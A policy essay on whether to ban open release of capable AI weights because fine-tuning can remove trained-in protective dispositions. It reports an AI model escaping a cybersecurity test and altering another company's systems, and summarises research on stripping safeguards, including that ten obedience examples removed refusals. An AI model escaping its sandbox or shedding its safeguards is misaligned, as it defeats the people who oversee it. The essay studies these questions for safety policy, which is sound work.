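# Banning the open release of AI models above a capability threshold when their safety training can be removed

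## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A ban on the open release of advanced AI would make it illegal to publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of any model above a stated level of capability. Developers could still build such models and sell access to them. The usual argument for restricting open release is that terrorists or criminals might misuse a powerful model. A less familiar argument is political. Some writers hold that the law should require AI models to be trained to protect people's collective control over their institutions, even against the instructions of whoever runs the model. If anyone who downloads a model can remove that training, the requirement fails for every model whose weights are public, and a ban on publishing them is one fallback.

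### Weights, open release and fine-tuning

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with what the user types. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of text and gradually adjust the weights until the output is close to what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs far less, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the developer's permission or knowledge.

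Developers choose how much access to give to their models. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. More often, a company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests through an app or an API, which lets one program communicate with another. Both kinds of model are called closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", although most of their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. The difference hardly matters for a ban, because the weights are enough to run a model and to change it. Licences are a weak control over how models are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

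The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples of the desired behaviour to adjust its weights. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a university can adapt one to a minority language. The same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing requests.

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through the company's own service. Customers can override safeguards that way too, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But the company can watch what these customers do and close their accounts, which nobody can do once the weights are on someone else's machine.

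### What a model can do and what it will do

Suppose a ministry hands its paperwork to a model. The model reads applications, drafts replies and regulations, prepares the minister's briefings and tracks whose signature each decision needs. The model's capability is its ability to do these tasks.

One day a senior civil servant orders the model to use the same work to shut out the elected officials, by reclassifying contested decisions as routine so that they never reach the minister, and by drafting procedures that the next government will find hard to reverse. The model declines. Its refusal reflects a disposition rather than a lack of skill, since the ministry already uses every skill the order requires in its daily work. If somebody now fine-tunes the model on examples of an assistant carrying out such orders, and the training works, the model will stop refusing but keep the skills needed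 to comply.

The overlap between good and bad uses affects what a law could do. To guard against biological weapons, a developer can try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. It is hard to see what a developer would remove to stop a model from subverting a ministry, since that relies on knowing how ministries work, which legitimate uses also require. Any protection has to come from the model's dispositions or from outside the model.

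Most real cases would also be less clear-cut than the ministry case. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, warns that some misuse of this sort is hard to separate from legal activity such as lobbying, and that the pattern may be visible only across many sessions. A model that sees one memo at a time might therefore have no reason to refuse.

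### Why obedient models might not be enough

A model is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or owner wants. By that standard, the ministry's model failed when it refused its user's request. One reason for building in such refusals is the fear that models that always follow instructions would gradually leave people with less say over their own societies.

Jan Kulveit and co-authors named this process gradual disempowerment in January 2025. They argue that steady improvement in AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe, without the sudden jump in ability or machine conspiracy that stories about AI catastrophe usually involve. On their account, economies and states have served human interests reasonably well because they could not run without people. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, firms needed workers, and even a culture died out if it did not keep its members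 alive and productive. Once machines do nearly everything these institutions needed people for, and do it better and more cheaply, much of the pressure that kept institutions responsive disappears. These losses then make one another worse. People who earn no wages have little to bargain with, a state that does not need them has less reason to protect what they own, and people whose culture is largely made by machines may come to regard all this as natural.

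Intent alignment does not obviously prevent this. A manager who replaces a department with AI gets what he asked for, and so does an official who lets a model draft the law because it drafts faster. Across a whole society, such choices produce a result that nobody chose, and anyone who holds back for the common good risks losing out to a competitor who doesn't.

Forethought argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on rulers throughout history, and that a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader would not provide it. It recommends that developers write rules against assisting a coup into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model ought to behave, and that governments require this through procurement, regulation and legislation. This is close to the mandatory dispositions at issue here.

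Forethought writes about seizures of power, though, and applying its work to gradual disempowerment is a large step. A model could refuse the particular orders involved in a coup, but gradual disempowerment might consist of thousands of reasonable requests, and it is unclear which of them a well-designed model should refuse. The model could perhaps warn that a delegation will be hard to reverse, or insist that an elected official approve it, but there is little experience to show whether that would be enough.

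Supporters want such dispositions in every capable model because a voluntary rule would put the developers who follow it at a competitive disadvantage. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers at an AI company press for ethical constraints on a system, and management overrules them, arguing that the constraints would harm productivity. Even if a developer kept the constraints, customers could buy a more compliant model elsewhere.

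*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and co-authors, disputes the diagnosis. It grants that wages would vanish but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who by default are human. They could spend it on the culture they prefer, and governments could tax whatever the machines earned. The heads of a few leading states and companies, warned by truthful AI advisers, would have strong reason to stop before they ruined themselves. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. They offer a guess that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario of Kulveit and co-authors and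 one other, and notes that such accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

The objection about capital owners is a good argument against the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but a weaker one against protective dispositions. If a few hundred owners and officials are likely to keep control while everyone else loses it, collective control is still gone, and according to the notes, markets and competition could cause this without anyone plotting it. A more fundamental objection in the same notes is that human beings are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good and refusing to do so a grave mistake. Someone who believes this will not want models that resist the handover.

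### The argument in steps

Put as a chain of premises, the case for a ban runs as follows.

1. Sufficiently capable AI models need dispositions that protect people's collective control over their institutions.
2. All such models must have these dispositions, whoever develops or runs them.
3. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the dispositions by fine-tuning.
4. Nobody can undo the publication of weights.
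5. No milder measure would give enough protection.
6. Therefore the law should bar the publication of weights above some level of capability.

The phrase "above some level" is there because a model too weak to run the ministry's paperwork cannot take much away from the minister.

The best-established premise is that publication is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. The developer also cannot force a fix on users, who decide for themselves whether to install it. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This asymmetry is a reason to wait when the risks are uncertain, but it may not justify a permanent ban, because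 waiting also has drawbacks.

Irreversibility may also matter less for gradual disempowerment than for weapons. A model that can help to make a pathogen stays dangerous for as long as a copy exists. Gradual disempowerment works through competition, which favours the best tools available, so a model that is several years out of date might do little harm even without its safety training. On the other hand, a slow process ought to give societies time to correct their mistakes, and once a model has been published they can no longer withdraw it.

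Experiments can also test whether fine-tuning removes a model's protective dispositions. The evidence so far mostly concerns refusals of plainly harmful requests.

The claim that every capable model needs protection is largely factual rather than a value judgement, because it depends on how many unprotected models it would take to cause serious harm. With biological weapons, one unprotected model in the wrong hands could be enough. A slow loss of control would result from many ordinary uses, so a society in which most models were protected might tolerate a few that were not. But the number of unprotected models might grow. If models stripped of their safety training do whatever their owners say and protected ones sometimes refuse, firms and officials under pressure will be tempted to switch. No one has measured how strong that temptation would be, and much of the argument depends on it.

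The opening premise includes a forecast that obedient models would erode collective control, and evidence can bear on this forecast. It also includes a value judgement, which evidence cannot settle, that collective control is worth keeping even if machines would govern better.

Support for the premise about milder measures is also mixed, and the argument seems weakest here. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer has to demonstrate safety before releasing more. Tse and colleagues describe a staged release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through an API followed, and the weights came last, after the safety evaluations were complete. Staging helps to discover what a model can do, but it does nothing to preserve the model's dispositions once the weights are out, so a tiered scheme protects collective control only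 while the weights are withheld.

Rules for users are a more serious alternative to a ban. A terrorist will ignore a law against running a modified model, but ministries and large companies operate openly, and auditors can inspect what they run. Forethought proposes such rules for governments, including that state AI should not serve partisan interests and that militaries should buy from several suppliers. If these rules worked, the law could allow open release and instead regulate the institutions where loss of control would happen. But the rules might well fail where the people in power are the ones who want the obedient model.

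Deciding what counts as "enough protection" also involves an unstated judgment about a ban's drawbacks. Open weights help researchers, small firms and poorer countries. Tse and colleagues also count the diffusion of power among their benefits, and if they are right, a ban would harm what it is supposed to protect. Someone could accept every factual claim in the list and still reject the conclusion because a ban would do too much harm.

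### A debate about other dangers

The public debate of 2026 is mostly about misuse. Bengio and colleagues focus mainly on malicious users when they discuss the risks of open weights, and a year earlier Özcan and colleagues named new pathogens and automated cyberattacks as the threats. Few published works seem to consider a ban for the sake of collective control. Tse and colleagues' framework covers misuse and accidents but deliberately omits loss of control and systemic risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these risks worse than closed release does. They say they will add them if such evidence appears.

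Anyone who argues for a ban on political grounds has to rely on evidence from research on pathogens and hacking, and only some of it applies. Release is equally irreversible whatever the danger. Tests of whether refusals survive fine-tuning are relevant, although refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent takes less judgement than refusing to help sideline a parliament. Estimates of how much danger a release adds are the least applicable, because they are based on what one attacker could do with the model. Tse and colleagues correctly report an absence of evidence, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a gradual shift in who makes decisions would produce few incidents to count.

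## Do trained-in dispositions survive fine-tuning?

The case for a ban assumes that anyone who has a model's weights can train away its protective dispositions. Experiments since 2023 support this for refusals of plainly harmful requests. Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, which leaves an attacker little to recover. But the skills needed to sideline a parliament are hard to leave out.

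### Ten examples and twenty cents

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two now-obsolete models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests: Meta's Llama-2, whose weights were public, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. To measure the effect, they assembled 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that the companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade how far each answer complied.

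Fine-tuning on a hundred or fewer examples of complying with harmful requests largely removed both models' refusals, even for requests that were not among the examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost less than twenty cents. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to build the safeguards.

Another of their tests is closer to the problem of collective control. The researchers wrote ten examples, none with harmful content, of an assistant that puts obedience to its user first. After fine-tuning on these, both models complied with almost any harmful request. A senior official who wanted the ministry's model to stop objecting would need much the same change, and might get it without training the model on any examples of a coup.

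Fine-tuning on popular public collections of ordinary instructions also made both models less safe, though less so than the deliberate attacks did. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to be harmless. Tse and colleagues count this unintended erosion among the accident risks of open models. It could matter a good deal for gradual disempowerment, which is thought to come about mostly through well-meaning people. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence might weaken the model's protective disposition without intending to or noticing.

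### Closed models have the same weakness

Defenders of open release can point out that one of the two models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was closed. If a customer could remove its safeguards for very little money, it seems odd to single out open models.

The reply is correct about how fragile the safeguards are, but OpenAI kept the altered weights. A provider that keeps the weights can monitor its customers, close their accounts, refuse a fine-tuning job, or test the altered model before serving it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that closed providers can also check who their customers are and run separate filters that block harmful requests and answers. A developer can publish such filters alongside open weights, but users can switch them off.

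These checks are imperfect. Qi and colleagues designed their ten obedience examples to show that an attacker could get past a provider that screens training data for harmful content, and they expected attackers and providers to keep adapting to each other. Testing the fine-tuned model is probably more reliable than inspecting the data, and a law could require providers to repeat the test after every fine-tuning job. That would give regulators a way to intervene that open release does not, but it would not stop a provider that wants to remove the disposition from its own model.

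### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method called TAR and applied it to refusals and to knowledge useful for making weapons. The paper describes TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks considered in the study.

Later attacks on models trained with TAR were more successful. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite two sets of re-tests in which these models struggled to resist fine-tuning. The models also wrote less fluently and lost abilities that the method should have left alone. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR in their own comparisons because it takes a lot of computing power and is delicate to run.

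Other methods have fared little better. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of text. They quote an explanation from earlier work by Jain and co-authors that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do, and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Developers train in refusals mostly in the later stages of training, using similar methods. If the explanation is right, a refusal is also a wrapper, and the next person to fine-tune the model can remove it about as easily as the developer added it.

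Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently difficult. Some people who see benefits in open models share this view. One co-author is a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts such models, and the paper counts the decentralisation of power among their benefits.

People outside laboratories also remove safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced open models from which people have deliberately removed the guardrails. They still think it is far too early to give up on tamper resistance, and call for more investment in it. Bengio and colleagues identify a gap in the evidence on how well these methods work in the real world, partly because nobody can yet reliably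 measure how robust a safeguard is. Better methods may well come, but for now a legislator would be wise to assume that a competent person can remove the refusals from a published model at little cost.

### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues got a much better result by filtering hazardous biology out of the text a model first learns from, instead of training it to refuse. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms typical of research relevant to biological weapons. A small language model could then judge whether each flagged document was hazardous. The strictest version of the filter skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each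 with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text.

The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) of biology papers related to the threat. The models still resisted relearning it, and withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the best safeguards added after initial training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though the same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material.

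The protection from data filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the relevant scientific abstract. When they included the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped by stopping models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They add that someone who can find the dangerous passage may not need much help from the model.

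They also acknowledge that computing power is a weak barrier to fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. One of their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more for very little extra money. They expect good training text to be scarcer. The harmless stand-in text they used, together with its tests, cost its makers over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might be much harder to put together.

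The experiment was also limited to small models that the researchers had not trained to follow instructions as a chatbot does. Casper and colleagues also mention that filtering did not work in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and suspect that the details of the filter matter. Still, *Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence that a protection can survive serious tampering, and it counts against the claim that all safeguards in open models are worthless.

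### Putting the knowledge where it can come out

Filtering keeps the knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A company that wanted to offer one model with virology knowledge and another without it would have to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the firm AE Studio and the AI company Anthropic, proposes a way around this.

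The GRAM method adds several small modules to the main body of the model, each reserved for one sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module is active and always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only part of the time. Much of the virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in that module. After training, the developer can switch the module off, or delete it before publishing the weights.

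The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and both methods removed more as the models grew. In one comparison, GRAM produced five versions of a model from a single training run, while filtering needed five runs. GRAM also worked better when only half of the training text was labelled by subject. With the module deleted, the model did about as well on the forbidden subject as an ordinary model would after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. Both models still had considerable ability in the subject, though the researchers suspect that in small models much of what remains is a general command of language.

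To see whether the deleted knowledge came back, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens per subject. The models resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones, and much better than models that had learned the subject and then undergone unlearning. But this was a tiny fraction of the text used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they say it represents a limited adversary. They expect that part of the knowledge would return with more data or computing power. They have not tested how the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into a usable assistant, affect the separation.

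In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic mentioned this research as a possible way to make open models safer, and also said that guardrails on open models are very difficult to apply. These remarks are compatible because GRAM controls what knowledge a model contains, while guardrails usually govern which requests it will carry out.

### Ordinary skills are hard to remove

Collective control depends on that second kind of protection, because shutting out the minister requires only the skills that the ministry's model uses every day. A developer could try to leave out those skills, such as planning, drafting and summarising, but no ministry would buy a model without them.

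O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents. They do not expect it to work for propensities, which need no precise knowledge, and among these they list harmful compliance and "aligning with a particular set of principles". The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* drew a different distinction. It said that filtering might work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple undesired behaviour, such as writing offensive text. By that distinction, filtering might work against subverting a constitution, which is certainly complex. O'Brien and colleagues' distinction is more useful here, because entrenching a ruler draws on law, history, management and tact, which are everywhere in the training text.

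The researchers call this distinction speculation, though they have some evidence for it. They tested models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Two earlier studies found that this kind of filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate, and the researchers who ran them guessed that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. If so, a developer who removed every account of how past leaders seized power might produce a model that fails to recognise a new attempt.

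Modular training runs into the same difficulty. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones. Casper and colleagues point out that hacking already raises this problem, because attackers and defenders need similar skills. With administration, the overlap is close to complete. It is unclear even how to label the data, since the same memo on emergency powers might serve a loyal civil servant or a plotter.

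The problem is worse when users can give a filtered model the missing information at run time. A terrorist may struggle to find the relevant papers, but an official who misuses the ministry's model supplies the organisation chart, pending files and rules of procedure as part of normal work.

None of the experiments described here tested a disposition to protect collective control. The prediction that such a disposition would not survive fine-tuning is based on its similarity to refusal, since both concern what a model is willing to do and developers would presumably train both by similar methods. The similarity is close enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a different result, but the analogy could still be wrong. A disposition that affects everything a model does might be harder to remove than a habit of declining certain requests, or it might be easier to lose by accident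 because it requires finer judgement.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could train a model to insist that elected officials approve certain decisions, fine-tune one copy on ordinary office work and another on examples of simple obedience, and then give both the same administrative tasks. They would also need to decide which answers are right, which would probably take longer than the training.

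### What "cannot survive" should mean

A law against releasing capable models whose protective dispositions don't survive fine-tuning has to specify whose efforts the dispositions must withstand, with what resources and for how many years. Without those limits, the law would forbid the release of every capable model, because enough retraining undoes any safeguard. If models only had to pass an easy test, they could all be released.

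In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) describes attackers by their technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. He wants developers to write down their assumptions about these before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. He had weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but the list also applies to other dangers.

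Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This is some comfort about small terrorist cells, but not about collective control, where the worry is a government, a ruling party or a large company, any of which would score highly on everything in Zhang's list. Tse and colleagues also note that anyone who makes a stripped version can pass it on to many others, so a test should assume that the attacker is the most capable group likely to share its results, rather than the average user.

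It is hard to decide how much fine-tuning a disposition should have to withstand. A regulator could borrow the figures from *Deep Ignorance* and require it to survive 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training to obey. None of the refusal safeguards described above comes close to meeting that standard. Even that might be too lenient, because attackers would not face the shortage of dangerous text that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow them. Anyone can write examples of an assistant obeying instructions, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten.

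Making a disposition harder to remove stops helping once removal costs as much as training a comparable model without it, because an attacker would then train the new model instead. Removing present safeguards costs far less than developing a leading model. A law could sensibly require removal to cost some fraction of the development cost, and the choice of fraction would be political.

A time limit matters because attacks improve after release while the published weights don't change. TAR passed its makers' tests but did badly in later ones. O'Brien and colleagues warn that tests like theirs show only the minimum an attacker could achieve, so a safeguard that holds on release day may fail a year later, when nobody can recall the model. A rule about collective control could perhaps cover only the period in which the model is good enough to compete for serious work, whereas a rule about pathogens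 would have to cover decades.

The rule also needs a pass mark. Qi and colleagues counted the share of harmful requests whose responses received the worst possible grade. A regulator would need a similar measure for a model that still objects to most improper orders but follows more of them than it did before fine-tuning. No existing measurement shows whether a civil service could tolerate a moderate rise in such lapses.

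Finally, the rule has to assign the burden of proof. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. If developers have to prove that a disposition will survive fine-tuning, they may never be able to, and the rule becomes a ban on every open model above the threshold. If the regulator has to prove that it will not survive, a short fine-tuning run would probably be enough to prove this with today's safeguards, so for now the outcome is the same. The choice would matter once somebody built a disposition that withstood every known attack. Putting the burden on developers would keep that model closed, while putting it on the regulator would allow its release and leave no remedy if a new attack later succeeded.

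## What kinds of prohibition have been proposed, and by whom?

People who argue about "banning open-weight AI" often have different laws in mind. A government could forbid anyone to publish weights. It could forbid its agencies or companies to use open models from a rival country. It could forbid the publication of only those models that exceed a capability threshold or fail a safety assessment. Or it could replace full publication with graded access, giving vetted users more access than the public. Only some of these laws would address the problem that users can remove a model's safety training.

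### A ban on all open weights

It is hard to find anyone who publicly supports banning open weights as a category. Fear of such a ban grew in July 2026, after the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. It suspected the laboratories of copying American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

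Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft led it and that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Many of them also have money at stake. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many backers want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI.

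Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to defend its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would shield Anthropic from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

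According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Such lobbying by Anthropic could be consistent with Amodei's statement, because he openly supports measures that would hold Chinese developers back, such as tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Lobbying by OpenAI would be harder to reconcile with the letter it signed.

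A ban on the whole category would cover thousands of small models, so it would be far broader than the argument from protective dispositions can justify.

### Bans on using Chinese models

The proposals with the most official support depend on where a model comes from. In July the White House reportedly preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, citing national security. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a newsletter commentary, noted in mid-October that the government had still not put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.

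A bill that advanced in Congress in early September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, went further in a report with twelve recommendations, urging the government to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A Homeland Security order already bars civilian agencies from using technology from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen's committees also found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that the coding company Anysphere built its main model on one of Moonshot's.

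These bans restrict the use of a model rather than its publication, and they would not protect its safety training. A Chinese model would be barred even if its safeguards could not be removed, while an American model stripped of its safeguards would remain legal.

A legislature could use procurement rules to keep modified models that lack protective dispositions out of public offices, whatever country they came from. This might be more useful than a restriction based on country of origin. Private companies could still use such models, though, and the government would have to enforce the rule against itself.

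### Thresholds and failed assessments

In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and co-authors recommended that developers not release the most capable models without restriction, and suggested staged release and gated access instead. Toh and Jain (2026) summarise this work in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They also report that in 2024 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor these models and to act as they became more capable.

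California came close to a restriction that year with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that never mentioned a ban. The July 2024 version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, well above the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Developers of such models would have had to write a safety policy giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued violators for fines of up to 10 percent of the training cost.

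These duties extended to versions that other people made by fine-tuning. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained why this was a problem for open release. Meta could not stop strangers from removing a published model's refusals, so the only way to comply might have been to keep the weights private. Wiener said that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought that any company it stopped would have deserved to be stopped. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later in 2024.

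SB 1047 would therefore have worked much like a ban on releasing models whose safeguards can be removed. A developer whose safeguards survived fine-tuning could have given the required assurance and published the model. But the bill defined critical harm by events such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its clause on models acting with limited human oversight required damage on the same scale. A legislature's gradual loss of influence over the civil service would be unlikely to qualify as critical harm.

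In 2026 the discussion moved from computing power to testing. Amodei wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, rather than anyone deciding this in advance. He adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would need to take part. He does not say what should happen to a model that fails.

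The US government has begun a voluntary review of advanced models that apparently leaves out open ones, though little about the programme is public. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the omission partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He agrees with the campaigners that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety reviews. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which escaped from a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy finds it absurd that this should exempt it from the tests its predecessor faced.

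MacCarthy also specifies what should happen to models that fail a review, which Amodei leaves open. He argues that mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban those models. For open models, this means restricting access through the sites that host the weights and the cloud companies that run them. He is less convincing on removable safeguards. Some opponents of reviews say there is no point in testing an open model's guardrails, because users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this possibility is no reason to leave them out.

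In his reply he justifies requiring safeguards, but he does not discuss whether the assessors should fine-tune a model before they test it. Requiring that step would change his proposal from a fairly mild rule into what would, for now, be a near-total ban on capable open models.

American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes that laboratories claiming this exemption should promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The aim is to encourage releases that companies might otherwise avoid. The institute concedes that the models would have to be good enough to compete with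 Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the companies' secrets, and that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. Laboratories that did not want the exemption could carry on as before, so the evaluation would be a condition of the exemption and not a general prohibition.

### China's draft licence

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of large models, including their weights. The requirement would cover models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or rank in the world's top ten in certain capabilities. Foreign customers could still use these models through an app or an API without a licence (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). As written, the proposal looks much like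 a capability threshold for open weights.

The draft may restrict open release very little in practice. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release, and it mentions "automatic authorization" as a possibility for open-sourcing. The exemption does not clearly cover a new model above the threshold that a developer wants to publish for the first time. The ministries also introduced a temporary duty to register exports, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that this question may be aimed at open-sourcing, and that companies have an incentive to release large models quickly before the rule becomes final.

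They found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed the threshold for training operations by 20 October, but that four had more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test could cover other models, since the draft names no ranking body and a high rank on a single measure might be enough. ChinaTalk reads the controls on leading models as mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property. A model with durable safeguards would need a licence like any other. The rule was still a draft in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

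### What Congress is considering

Several American bills would let the government stop a release, although none is specifically about open weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill has eleven co-sponsors from both parties.

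Such an order could keep a dangerous model's weights private only if issued before publication. The requirement that a catastrophe be imminent also fits a weapon better than a process that takes years.

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a broader power for the government to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft bill would also place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The effect on open models would depend on what counts as unsafe.

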